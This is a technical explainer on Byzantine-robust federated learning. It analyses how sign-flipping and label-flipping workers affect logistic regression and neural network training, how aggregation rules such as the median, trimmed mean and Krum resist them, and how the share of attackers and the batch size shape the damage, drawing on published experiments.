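Two of the four examples are now on the wrong side of the boundary. Without flipped labels, the first parameter could grow until every score was large. The flipped copy of (1, 0) holds it near 1.64, because that copy's loss rises almost in proportion to the score. At that value, the first parameter adds only about 0.08 to the score of each of the three small examples. The fit then raises the second parameter to bring (0.05, 0.25) closer to its target, which pushes the other two scores below zero. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) similarly explains the theorem by noting that flipped examples far from the boundary have such large losses that reducing those losses takes priority.

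If the fifth worker flips signs instead, the server receives exactly 0.6 times the honest gradient, since all five workers hold the same data. Training then ends with all four examples classified correctly. So label flipping does much more damage here than sign flipping, even though neither attacker scales up its vector.

Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure to the linear model rather than the loss. They show that richer models, such as decision trees, learn the right classifier from the same flipped data with the same kind of loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues likewise prove that, for all the usual classification losses, random flips are harmless when the model can represent any function.

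Experiments on real images fit this pattern. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, kept all the data in one place and added label-flipped examples equal in number to 3% of the MNIST digit training set. Accuracy fell by 1.52 percentage points for logistic regression (from 92.35% to 90.83%), by 0.05 points for a three-layer neural network and by 0.01 points for a convolutional network, a type designed for images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.45 points for a small convolutional network and by 0.16 points for a much larger one.

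**The data are finite.** Label smoothing gives every example a soft target, whereas under label flipping each example has one hard label, right or wrong, and the targets are soft only on average over many similar examples. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured the effect by mislabelling a random share of CIFAR-10 training images, again with all the data in one place. When 40% of labels were wrong, the true class was still by far the most common label for any kind of image, so the ideal classifier was unchanged, but the accuracy of an eight-layer network trained with the usual loss fell from 93.5% to 69.7%. With one of the paper's own losses, designed to resist label noise, accuracy reached 88.2% on the same labels, so most of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

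Flipping the labels of only one class moves the decision boundary. Suppose the attackers relabel spam as legitimate mail but leave legitimate mail alone. Among messages whose true probability of being spam is q, the share labelled spam falls to (1 − δ)q, which is above one half only if q is above 1/(2(1 − δ)). At δ = 0.2 the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.625, and the filter lets through messages with q between those values. Flipping both labels has a similar one-sided effect if the attackers' data comes mostly from one class.

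### Convexity

A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Convex losses are easy to train on because any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The logistic loss of a linear model is convex in θ for either label.

Under label flipping, the server averages convex losses, some with right labels and some with wrong ones, so the average loss is convex whatever data the workers hold and however many of them are attackers. Label flipping adds sx to each attacked gradient. Since sx does not depend on θ, this changes the slope of the loss by the same amount everywhere and leaves its curvature unchanged.

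Sign flipping subtracts the attackers' losses from the honest workers' losses, and a difference between convex functions need not be convex. With plenty of IID data, the difference is still convex because it equals 1 − 2δ times the original loss. When the attackers' data differ from the honest workers', the result can be much worse. Suppose there is one parameter and every example has a positive label. Four honest workers hold x = 1, and one Byzantine worker holds x = 10.

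- Under sign flipping, the average loss is 0.8 log(1 + e^(−θ)) − 0.2 log(1 + e^(−10θ)). If θ starts above about 0.15, it rises and the model ends up right. If θ starts at 0, it falls forever and the loss falls with it, without limit.
- Under label flipping, the average loss is 0.8 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^(10θ)). It has a single minimum at about θ = −0.13, which training reaches from any starting point.

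Both attacks can defeat the honest majority here, because an input ten times as large gives a gradient ten times as large. But the label-flipped model settles at a small wrong value, while the sign-flipped model either recovers completely or diverges, depending on where it starts.

### The hinge loss

The factor eᵐ is specific to the logistic loss, and other losses give other ratios. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − m), so the honest gradient is −sx when the margin is below 1 and zero when it is above 1.

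| Margin | Honest | Sign-flipped | Label-flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | −sx | +sx | 0 |
| between −1 and 1 | −sx | +sx | +sx |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 | +sx |

With hinge loss, the two attacks send the same vector when an example's margin is between −1 and 1. The sign flipper sends a zero vector for margins above 1, where the model is comfortably right, and the label flipper does so for margins below −1, where the model is badly wrong. Logistic loss gives a similar pattern, but the change is gradual. Under mean aggregation with IID data, a label-flipping minority stops an unambiguous example's margin at 1. Unlike the logistic limit of 1.39, this limit is the same for every δ between zero and one half.

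For a general loss φ(m), a sign flipper sends −φ′(m)sx and a label flipper sends −φ′(−m)sx. They agree at every margin only if φ′(m) = φ′(−m), which means that φ(m) + φ(−m) is constant. Van Rooyen and colleagues find the same condition for a strong form of robustness to random label flips. If the two attacks coincide, label flipping can only shrink the average gradient to 1 − 2δ times its original size, so the trained model stays the same, even if it is linear.

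The only convex losses that satisfy the condition are straight lines. Van Rooyen and colleagues propose 1 − m, the hinge loss without its flat part, and call it the "unhinged" loss. A larger margin always lowers this loss, so it has no minimum and the experimenter has to limit the size of the parameters. Some non-convex losses, such as σ(−m), also satisfy the condition, but they are harder to train on.

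The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a linear model to keep its boundary. The squared loss (1 − m)² doesn't meet the condition, but a linear model trained with it still keeps its boundary. The gradient of this loss depends linearly on both the score and the label, so label flipping multiplies the best parameters by 1 − 2δ, which leaves the sign of every score unchanged.

### More than two classes

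A classifier with C classes computes one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p₁, …, p_C that add up to 1. Each class j has its own parameters, whose gradient on an example with input x is (pⱼ − Tⱼ)x, where Tⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives this formula as the basis of a stronger label-flipping attack.

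Suppose the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first class is correct, and the attacker changes the label to the third. The table lists the multiples of x in each gradient.

| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 (false label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sign-flipped | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Label-flipped | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

Sign flipping still reverses the whole gradient. Label flipping changes only the entries for the true class and the false one, so it no longer reverses the gradient's direction, even for a single example. The entry for class 2 is the same as an honest worker's, because neither worker's label is class 2. If the model were wrongly confident in class 2, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the honest and label-flipped gradients would point in broadly the same direction, and the attacker would help to correct the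 mistake.

With more than two classes, sign flipping still scales the average gradient by 1 − 2δ. For label flipping, the average targets depend on the rule for choosing false labels. If attackers draw labels at random from all classes, the targets are those of label smoothing, and the most likely class remains the most likely for any δ below 1. The common rule that reverses the class numbers moves all of the lost probability to one partner class, which can change the ideal decision even when attackers are a small minority. Take a blurred CIFAR-10 picture that is a cat with probability 0.40, a deer with 0.35 and a dog with 0.25. The rule swaps deer with dogs and cats with frogs. At δ = 0.2, the share of "cat" labels falls to 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, since there are no "frog" labels to flip to "cat". The share of "deer" labels is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.33, so the ideal decision changes from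 cat to deer.

### Neural networks

A neural network with two classes also ends in a single score z, but z is no longer a weighted sum of the inputs. By the chain rule, its honest gradient is −sσ(−m) times the gradient of z with respect to the parameters. The three formulas therefore hold in every layer, with that gradient in place of x, and so do the ratio eᵐ and the softened targets. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi similarly point out that the last layer is itself a logistic regression if one treats the previous layer's output as the features. Convexity does not carry over, because the score is not linear in the parameters. A network's loss has many valleys even without an attack, and a softened target can lead training into a different one.

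The multi-class formula also implies that when attackers relabel one source class as one target class, their gradients differ most from honest ones in the last-layer parameters of those two classes, so a defence could look for label flipping there. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* bases its detection method on these parameters alone. *FL-Defender* (2022) explains that label flipping is hard to detect by comparing whole updates because attackers and honest workers have the same aims on all the other classes, and in a large model this shared part makes their updates similar in both length and angle.

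The gap should widen as training proceeds, because the honest entry for the true class, p − 1, approaches 0 while the attacker's entry, p, approaches 1. LFighter, a defence that Peng and colleagues describe, relies on this widening. It clusters the workers' gradients for the relevant classes and discards the smaller, denser cluster. Peng and colleagues report that it works well only when the workers hold similar data.

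Gradient lengths may differ much less than the ratio eᵐ suggests. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared average gradient lengths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with every image scaled to length 1, and found that attackers' gradients were between 0.04% and 2.8% longer than honest workers'. The difference was probably small because the short inputs and a learning rate of only 0.001 kept the margins small. When the model gives all classes equal probability, a wrong label produces a gradient of the same length as the right one. In such a setting, a defence that rejects or shortens unusually long vectors would have almost no effect on label flippers.

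## How does the damage grow with the fraction of adversarial workers?

Under mean aggregation, the answer depends mostly on whether the attackers scale what they send. Unscaled sign flips leave 1 − 2δ of the honest step on IID data, so they can't turn training around unless the attackers are a majority. If each attacker sends −c times its gradient instead, the server receives on average

(1 − δ)∇L − cδ∇L = (1 − (1 + c)δ)∇L

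The average step is zero at δ = 1/(1 + c) and raises the loss at larger δ. The table gives the average step as a multiple of the honest step for the plain flip (c = 1) and for the factors used in *RSA* (c = 4) and *Zeno++* (c = 10).

| δ | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −2.30 |
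| 0.40 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −3.40 |
| Training reverses above | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The choice of c can therefore decide a paper's result. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, plain averaging keeps 60% of its step at c = 1, makes no progress on average at c = 4 and increases the loss at c = 10. A paper could accurately describe any of these three experiments as a test of averaging against sign flipping with 20% of workers Byzantine.

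For any δ above zero, attackers can reverse training by scaling their flipped vectors by a factor above (1 − δ)/δ. A single attacker needs a factor above 24 among 25 workers and above 999 among 1,000. Vectors that long are easy to spot, and a server can remove most of the attacker's advantage by capping the length of each vector.

### Unscaled attacks on plain averaging

Unscaled flips multiply the number of steps needed for the same progress by 1/(1 − 2δ), so the slowdown grows faster than linearly with δ. Training takes 1.25 times as many steps at δ = 0.1, 2.5 times at 0.3 and 10 times at 0.45. In an experiment with a fixed number of rounds, this delay may appear as lost accuracy even if the model would have reached the same accuracy with more rounds.

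A label flipper that follows the protocol has no factor c to choose. Under averaging, it caps the model's confidence, and the cap falls steadily as δ rises. The next table shows the probability that a logistic regression assigns to the correct class, again after 1,000 steps of training on a single positive example.

| δ | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.900 |
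| 0.2 | 0.983 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.974 | 0.700 |
| 0.4 | 0.948 | 0.600 |
| 0.45 | 0.898 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Sign flipping does little here until δ is close to one half. Label flipping lowers confidence by ten points for each increase of 0.1 in δ. But the classification is correct in every row except the last, so a plot of accuracy against δ would be flat for both attacks and then drop at one half. With real data, accuracy can fall earlier because some examples are ambiguous and no model fits them all perfectly.

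### Why no rule works at one half

Label flipping gives a simple proof that no aggregation rule using only the workers' vectors can be guaranteed to work when half the workers are adversarial. Suppose ten workers have IID data with two classes, where five honest workers have the true labels and five attackers have them reversed. Each worker sends the gradient computed on its own data. If the second five were instead the honest ones, the server would receive the same ten vectors, so the rule would produce the same update. The two cases call for opposite classifiers, so the rule fails in at least one of them. If more than half the workers are adversarial, the server does worse still by siding with the majority.

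*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that when f ≥ n/2, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed bound on the error, however large. The proof assumes that the server has no information except what the workers send. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a server with some verified examples of its own can tolerate a Byzantine majority, because it can check whether a proposed step lowers the loss on those examples. In the case of the ten workers, this check would show which five to believe.

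### Resilience coefficients

Below one half, robust rules still make errors, and theorists measure how large these can get. Farhadkhani and colleagues define a rule's resilience coefficient λ by requiring

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between any two vectors in S)

for all possible vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them, where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The set S stands for the honest workers. Since the server doesn't know who they are, the inequality has to hold for every candidate set at once. A smaller λ means a better guarantee.

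No rule can have λ below f/(n − f), which equals δ/(1 − δ). Suppose f = 1, four workers send 0 and one sends 1. If the worker sending 1 is Byzantine, the honest workers all agree, so the allowed error is zero and the rule must output 0. But if one of the workers sending 0 is Byzantine instead, the rule still outputs 0, while the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 1/4 and the largest distance between them is 1, so the rule is wrong by 1/4 of that distance. The same argument with f ones and n − f zeros gives f/(n − f).

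The table compares this lower bound with the coefficients that Farhadkhani and colleagues prove, for 25 workers and a model with many parameters. "Krum*", their variant of Krum, scores each vector after ignoring the f vectors farthest from it, instead of f + 1. This raises the number of attackers it tolerates from 11 to 12 of 25. The factor Δ is the smaller of 2√(n − f) and √d, where d is the number of parameters.

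| Rule | λ | f = 1 | f = 5 | f = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | f/(n − f) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Trimmed mean | Δ · f/(n − f) | 0.41 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Median | Δ · n/(2(n − f)) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Krum* | 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient rises fastest because it starts near zero. With one attacker, the trimmed mean drops two of the 25 values and averages the rest, so the result is close to the mean of all 25. The median and Krum* have large coefficients even with a single attacker, because neither averages. For example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 is 0 and the mean is 0.4, so the two differ even without an attack.

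These figures are guarantees, so a rule may perform better than its coefficient implies, and the ranking depends partly on the method of proof. When the model has one parameter, Δ is 1 and the trimmed mean matches the lower bound exactly. Allouah and colleagues later removed the dependence on the number of parameters by using the robustness coefficient κ, which depends on the average spread of the honest vectors rather than the largest distance between them.

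For models trained on IID data, λ translates into training time. In the theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues, the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to 1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f), if one ignores constants. For a rule that attained the lower bound, this quantity would be 0.08 with one attacker among 25 workers, 1.3 with five and 8.7 with eleven. The guarantee thus holds for any minority of attackers but demands about a hundred times as many steps at eleven as at one. (It is a worst case over all attacks. A plain sign flip need not cost nearly that much.)

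### Why the bounds grow near the limit

The median shows most clearly how the damage grows. With 25 workers, it is the 13th smallest value. If 5 attackers all send values above the honest ones, as sign flippers do for any parameter whose gradient is negative and large compared with the noise, the median is the 13th smallest of 20 honest values, slightly above their middle. With 11 attackers it is the 13th of 14, and with 12 it is the largest honest value. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the expected error is 0.05 standard deviations with one attacker, 0.3 with five, 1.2 with eleven and 1.7 with twelve. One more attacker would move the median outside the honest range, and the error would then have no limit.

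The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values, so it averages fewer values as f grows. With 25 workers, it keeps 23 values when f = 1, 15 when f = 5 and only the median when f = 12. The server has to choose f in advance. If it trims one value from each end and two attackers send enormous positive numbers, one of those numbers is included in the average.

Krum protects less well as the number of attackers, f, grows, because colluding attackers can supply more of the neighbours it counts. At f = 5, it adds up the distances from each vector to its 18 nearest neighbours, so five attackers that send identical vectors still need to be near 14 honest ones. At f = 11, it counts only 12 neighbours, and eleven attackers sending identical vectors supply ten of them, so they need to be near only two honest ones.

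As the fraction of adversarial workers approaches one half, the coefficient κ grows without limit, while the lower bound on λ never exceeds 1. Near one half, the attackers can outvote all the other honest workers by copying a single unusual one. Suppose there are 25 workers, of which f = 12 are adversarial, and twelve honest workers send 1 while the thirteenth sends 0. If the attackers also send 0, the server receives thirteen zeros and twelve ones. It must output 0, because the thirteen workers that agree perfectly could be the honest ones. The honest mean is 12/13, so the error is almost as large as the largest distance between honest workers, and λ has to be at least 0.92. The honest workers' average squared distance from their mean is only 0.07, and the squared error is twelve times that, so κ has to be at least 12.

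The coefficients of specific rules are still known only to within wide ranges. For Krum with 25 workers, Bareilles and colleagues bound κ between 1.5 and 7.8 when f = 5, and between 6 and 27 when f = 11. For MultiKrum averaging 20 vectors at f = 5, they bound it between 1.3 and 4.4. Theory confirms that the guarantees weaken towards the limit, but the exact rate isn't yet known.

Some guarantees also require the fraction of attackers to be well below one half. According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, the proof for centred clipping covers only fractions below 1/9.7, which means at most two attackers among 25 workers. The rule may well tolerate more attackers in practice.

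### An experiment with 60 clients

*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) varies the fraction of attackers from 0 to 40% in a benchmark of about 1,500 runs. It tests six robust rules against six attacks, using a batch size of 64 and dividing the training images of Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and of CIFAR-10 among 60 clients. Every client takes part in every round. If the server instead drew a random subset, as many federated systems do, attackers could by chance make up at least half of the clients in a round. With 30% attackers and ten clients drawn per round, this would happen in about 15% of rounds.

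Neither simple attack did much damage on IID data with one gradient step per round. Sign flipping on Fashion MNIST barely affected any of the six rules, even when 30% of the clients (18) were attackers. Label flipping was ineffective against most of the rules.

With 20 local steps per round, sign flipping became far more damaging. On Fashion MNIST, nine attackers (15% of clients) were enough to defeat four of the six rules. DnC, perhaps the worst affected of the four, failed with three attackers (5%), although it had withstood 20% in its original tests.

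The likely reason is that local steps turn an unscaled flip into a scaled one, because a sign flipper in this benchmark reverses the gradient at every local step. In the earlier example, a parameter θ with loss θ²/2 starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, which is also the benchmark's local rate. Twenty honest steps change θ by −0.88, while twenty flipped steps change it by +5.7. The attacker's report is therefore 6.5 times as long as an honest one, and plain averaging would reverse at δ = 0.13 instead of 0.5. The factor depends on how curved the loss is, so 6.5 is only an illustration. But it suggests why a result for sign flipping at 30% of workers may be a poor guide to the same attack at 5% when clients take several local steps.

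Li and colleagues plot accuracy under sign-flipping and label-flipping but tabulate it only for ALIE, an attack that shifts the honest mean by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation. The accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10 for training without momentum.

| Rule | 10% attackers | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.1 | 82.9 | 73.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| Median | 69.4 | 46.0 | 27.9 |

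Accuracy with the mean falls by 3 points when the number of attackers rises from 6 to 9, and by another 9 points when it rises from 9 to 12. The median can in theory withstand 29 attackers out of 60, but it loses most of its accuracy with 12. All guarantees end at the theoretical limit, but accuracy can collapse well before that. Other settings matter as much as the fraction of attackers. When clients send momentum instead of their latest gradients, accuracy with 20% attackers is 85.9% for the mean and 52.2% for the median.

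### How large are real fractions?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argues that nearly all such experiments assume far too many attackers. Earlier work on attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy had assumed that 20 to 50% of workers were adversarial. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which learns to predict the next word from its users' typing, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per cheap phone, the hardware alone would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead hire a network of hacked phones, but would have to hide it from security software and update its code whenever the app changed. People with such skills and access could earn more from bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might gain control of a large share of phones, but could probably take over the server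 too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

The paper puts realistic fractions at no more than 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for gradient attacks, where the attacker has to break into each device. With a billion phones, those fractions are still a million and 100,000 devices. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging at these fractions, taken from the paper's introduction. The data poisoning attack flips labels on very large sets of examples. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

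| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Gradient attack, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With robust rules, most accuracy losses stayed below one point even when 1% of workers were attackers. A simple cap on the length of each update protected the model about as well as MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. The cap also needs much less computation than MultiKrum, which has to compare every pair of updates, and a large system may collect 5,000 updates in one round. Some robust rules reduce accuracy more than these attackers do. For example, Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and 1,000 clients, even without an attack.

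The case for plain averaging is weaker than the case for a length cap. Averaging withstood the attacks largely because the server drew only 25 to 50 clients per round. With 0.01% of clients compromised and 50 drawn, the server picks a compromised client in about one round in 200. If it drew 5,000, this would happen in about 39% of rounds, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger draws make gradient attacks on averaging more harmful. They also score a model by its highest accuracy during training, as *ByzFL* does, so a model keeps its good score even if one enormous vector ruins it late in training. The size of the damage is also uncertain. For FEMNIST, the detailed results give losses of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from gradient attacks, whereas the introduction's figures imply 2 and 10.

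Defenders of the larger fractions can argue that a guarantee for every δ below one half also covers 0.1%, and Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that high fractions are interesting in theory. Defenders can also point to collaborations among organisations, which have between 2 and 100 members by Shejwalkar and colleagues' count, so a single bad member is at least 1% of the workers. In the groups of three to six hospitals that Malkani describes, it is between 17 and 33%. Malkani's largest skin-image centre holds more than half of the training images, so if the server weighted each centre by its number of images, one unscaled sign flipper there would be enough to reverse training on IID data.

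Shejwalkar and colleagues answer that gradient attacks are implausible in such groups because banks and hospitals sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk prosecution. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging, but they assumed the poisoners were individual customers or patients whose records reach an otherwise honest organisation.

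Their answer is persuasive about deliberate sabotage but much less so about accidents. A contract doesn't prevent a sign error in one hospital's training code or a column of labels coded the wrong way round, and either mistake would affect everything the hospital sends. Experiments with 20% attackers test a situation that will probably never arise for a keyboard app, but with five hospitals 20% is the smallest fraction that can be tested, because it represents a single faulty hospital.

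## Why does batch size matter?

A robust rule can reject a false vector only if that vector stands out from the normal variation among honest workers' gradients, which depends on the batch size B. Here σ is the standard deviation of the gradient on a single example, not the logistic function. On IID data, honest gradients scatter around the true gradient g with variance σ²/B, and unscaled sign-flipped gradients scatter around −g with the same variance. The two centres are 2|g| apart, so a rule can separate the groups only when 2|g| is large compared with the scatter, σ/√B.

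### The median of a noisy mixture

Take one parameter and a very large number of workers, a fifth of whom flip signs. Let g = 1 and σ = 10, and suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution. With s = 10/√B, the median M of all the values solves

0.8 Φ((M − 1)/s) + 0.2 Φ((M + 1)/s) = 0.5

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Batch size B | Scatter s | Gap divided by scatter | Median |
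|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.97 |

Plain averaging gives 0.6 at every batch size, so the median is no better than the mean at B = 1. At that batch size, the honest and flipped values overlap so heavily that they form a single, nearly symmetrical hump, and the median is close to the mean. With large batches, almost all the flipped values lie below almost all the honest ones. The median then has three eighths of the honest values below it, which puts it 0.32 standard deviations below their centre. This error of 0.32 s halves each time the batch size quadruples.

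Scaling up the flipped gradients hurts the mean but not the median. If the attackers send −10 times their gradients, the mean is −1.2, but the median is 0.73 at B = 1 and 0.77 at B = 100, slightly better than under the plain flip. The factor of 10 also multiplies the attackers' noise, so at B = 1 their values fall above the median almost as often as below it.

Distance-based rules such as Krum face the same difficulty. The average squared distance between two honest gradients is 2σ²/B, and between an honest gradient and a flipped one it is 2σ²/B + 4g². In the example, these averages are 200 and 204 at B = 1, 2 and 6 at B = 100, and 0.02 and 4.02 at B = 10,000.

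The original theorem for Krum requires the true gradient to be large relative to the noise. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) explains that many other rules have guarantees under the same kind of condition. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a defence may still survive a particular attack when it isn't met. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) measured the ratio of noise to gradient at several batch sizes and compared it with the limits for two rules, noting that the ratio must be lower when f is larger. However, the measurements cover only the first 100 steps of training, when the gradient is usually still large.

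### Late in training

Near the end of training, g approaches zero, but the scatter may not shrink with it. In the example, if g falls from 1 to 0.1, the batch must be 100 times as large to keep the same ratio of gap to scatter. At g = 0.1, the median recovers only 71% of the true gradient with a batch of 10,000, the same share as with a batch of 100 at g = 1.

The noise persists because the gradients of individual examples can cancel without being small. Suppose a logistic regression has only one input, x = 1, and its label is positive with probability 0.8. At the best fit, the model gives the positive class a probability of 0.8. The gradient is then −0.2 on a positive example and 0.8 on a negative one, which averages to zero but has a standard deviation of 0.4. (If the labels had no ambiguity, the noise would fade as the model learned them.)

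A plain sign flip also shrinks as g shrinks. In the mixture above, the median never falls below 0.6g, so the attack slows the last part of training but does not reverse it. The remaining noise is more useful to attacks that stay within it, such as ALIE, whose shift depends on the honest workers' standard deviation and not on g.

Label flippers' gradients, by contrast, stay large. At the best fit in this example, their average gradient is 0.6 and the honest average is 0. This gap is the same for every θ, because flipping a label adds sx to the gradient and the average of sx doesn't depend on θ. With B = 100, the gap is 15 times the scatter of 0.04, so the server can separate the groups throughout training. If a fifth of the workers flip labels, training with the median gives a probability of about 0.79, close to the correct 0.80, while training with the mean gives 0.68. The gap is exactly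 constant only for a linear model with two classes. In a neural network the features change during training, but a confident model still has a large loss on a false label.

With small batches, the median can also be a poor estimate of the mean gradient when every worker is honest. At B = 1 in this example, 80% of workers send the gradient of a positive example, so the median is always that gradient and pushes the probability towards 1. Karimireddy and colleagues give another case, a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. Adding workers does not close this gap, but averaging over a larger batch does, because averages of many examples are distributed more symmetrically than single examples. For this reason, they warn against using the median or Krum with small batches.

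### The best batch size for a fixed amount of computation

If computation were free, the operator could simply use enormous batches. With a fixed budget, a larger batch means fewer updates, and Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, work out where the balance lies. (Their first version appeared in 2023 as *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.)

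They start from a definition by Karimireddy and colleagues. Let ρ² be an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. A rule qualifies as robust if, for every δ up to some maximum,

expected squared error ≤ cδρ²

where the error is the distance between the rule's output and the honest mean, and c is a constant for the rule. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no rule can avoid a worst-case error of order δρ². On IID data each honest gradient has variance of at most σ²/B, so ρ² is at most 2σ²/B and the squared error is at most 2cδσ²/B. An operator can hardly change δ, and other researchers had already worked on c, so Yang and colleagues set out to reduce ρ.

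Let C be the total number of example gradients that honest workers compute. Over T updates, C = TBn(1 − δ), so T is inversely proportional to B. Putting this into the known convergence theorem for robust training with momentum gives an upper bound on the average squared length of the true gradient during training:

U(B) = A₁ + A₂/√B + A₃B

The A₂ term comes from the aggregation error and vanishes when δ = 0. The A₃ term is the price of making fewer updates. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best batch size:

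B* = (A₂/2A₃)^(2/3) = [3cδ(1 + cδn)σ⁴C / (16L²F₀²n²(1 − δ))]^(1/3)

Here L limits how fast the gradient can change as the model moves, and F₀ limits how far the starting loss is above the minimum. B* grows with δ because the same noise does more harm when the fraction of attackers is larger. Doubling σ multiplies B* by about 2.5, and multiplying the computing budget by eight doubles B*. At δ = 0 the formula gives zero, but Yang and colleagues caution against reading this as advice to use tiny batches, which would waste hardware and require a lot of communication.

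The formula is more useful for predicting whether B* rises or falls than for choosing its value, because an operator rarely knows σ, L, F₀ or δ, and the proven constants are loose. For centred clipping, for example, Karimireddy and colleagues prove the bound with c = 4,000. Yang and colleagues repeat the derivation with the coefficient κ, which covers Krum, the trimmed mean and the median for any δ below one half, and also find that B* rises with δ.

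### Batch sizes from 32 to 1,024

Their experiments train ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with eight workers and IID data. Every run makes 160 passes over the data, with momentum β = 0.9. The batch size per worker ranges from 32, a common choice in earlier work, to 1,024. Because the number of passes is fixed, going from the smallest batch size to the largest cuts the number of updates from about 31,000 to under 1,000. For each setting, Yang and colleagues try eight learning rates and report the best final test accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent for the coordinate-wise median. In the last column, attackers send −10 times the true vector, a scaled sign flip that the paper calls "bit-flipping".

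| Batch size | No attack | ALIE, 1 of 8 | ALIE, 3 of 8 | Scaled sign flip, 3 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.3 | 86.5 | 33.1 | 86.8 |
| 64 | 91.8 | 88.1 | 55.7 | 87.1 |
| 128 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 66.4 | 87.4 |
| 256 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| 512 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| 1,024 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Without an attack, the smallest batch does best. Under ALIE, the best size is 128 with one attacker and 512 with three, and with three attackers the choice of batch size makes a difference of 50 percentage points. The best size also rises for the other rules. It goes from 128 to 512 for centred clipping and from 128 to 256 for the geometric median, which outputs the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The version of the formula with κ predicts that B* is 2.8 times as large with three attackers as with one, for both the median and the geometric median.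 The measured increases are fourfold for the median and twofold for the geometric median, which is about as close as possible when each batch size tested is double the last.

Batch size matters far less under the scaled sign flip. The median's best result is only 0.6 points above its result at 32, and Krum does best at 32, where its accuracy of 91.1% is the same as with no attack. Krum easily rejects vectors ten times too long at any of these batch sizes. Larger batches do reduce the median's accuracy loss relative to the unattacked run at the same batch size, from 5.5 points at 32 to 1.9 at 512 (part of each loss comes from the missing data of the three attackers). But the unattacked run loses 5.0 points over that range because it makes fewer updates, so the median's final accuracy hardly benefits.

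An experimenter who tested only this sign flip would therefore conclude that small batches are fine. Yang and colleagues did not test the plain sign flip or label flipping, so the case for larger batches against those two attacks rests on the theory.

Results under inner product manipulation (IPM) were mixed. With three attackers, the best batch size was 64 for the median, 256 for centred clipping and 512 for the geometric median. Krum's accuracy was 10%, the same as random guessing, at every batch size. Three attackers among eight workers is more than Krum is designed to tolerate. The attackers also send identical vectors, so two of the three neighbours Krum counts for each attacker are at distance zero, whatever the batch size.

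Yang and colleagues also propose normalised momentum, in which the server rescales the aggregated vector so that every step has the length set by the learning rate. Under ALIE with three attackers, this raised the median's accuracy from 33.1% to 61.3% at a batch size of 32, and from 83.3% to 86.0% at 512. Combining larger batches with normalisation worked better than either alone. Larger batches also saved time because the workers and server exchanged vectors less often. With centred clipping and no attack, training took 2,007 seconds at a batch size of 32 and 315 seconds at 512.

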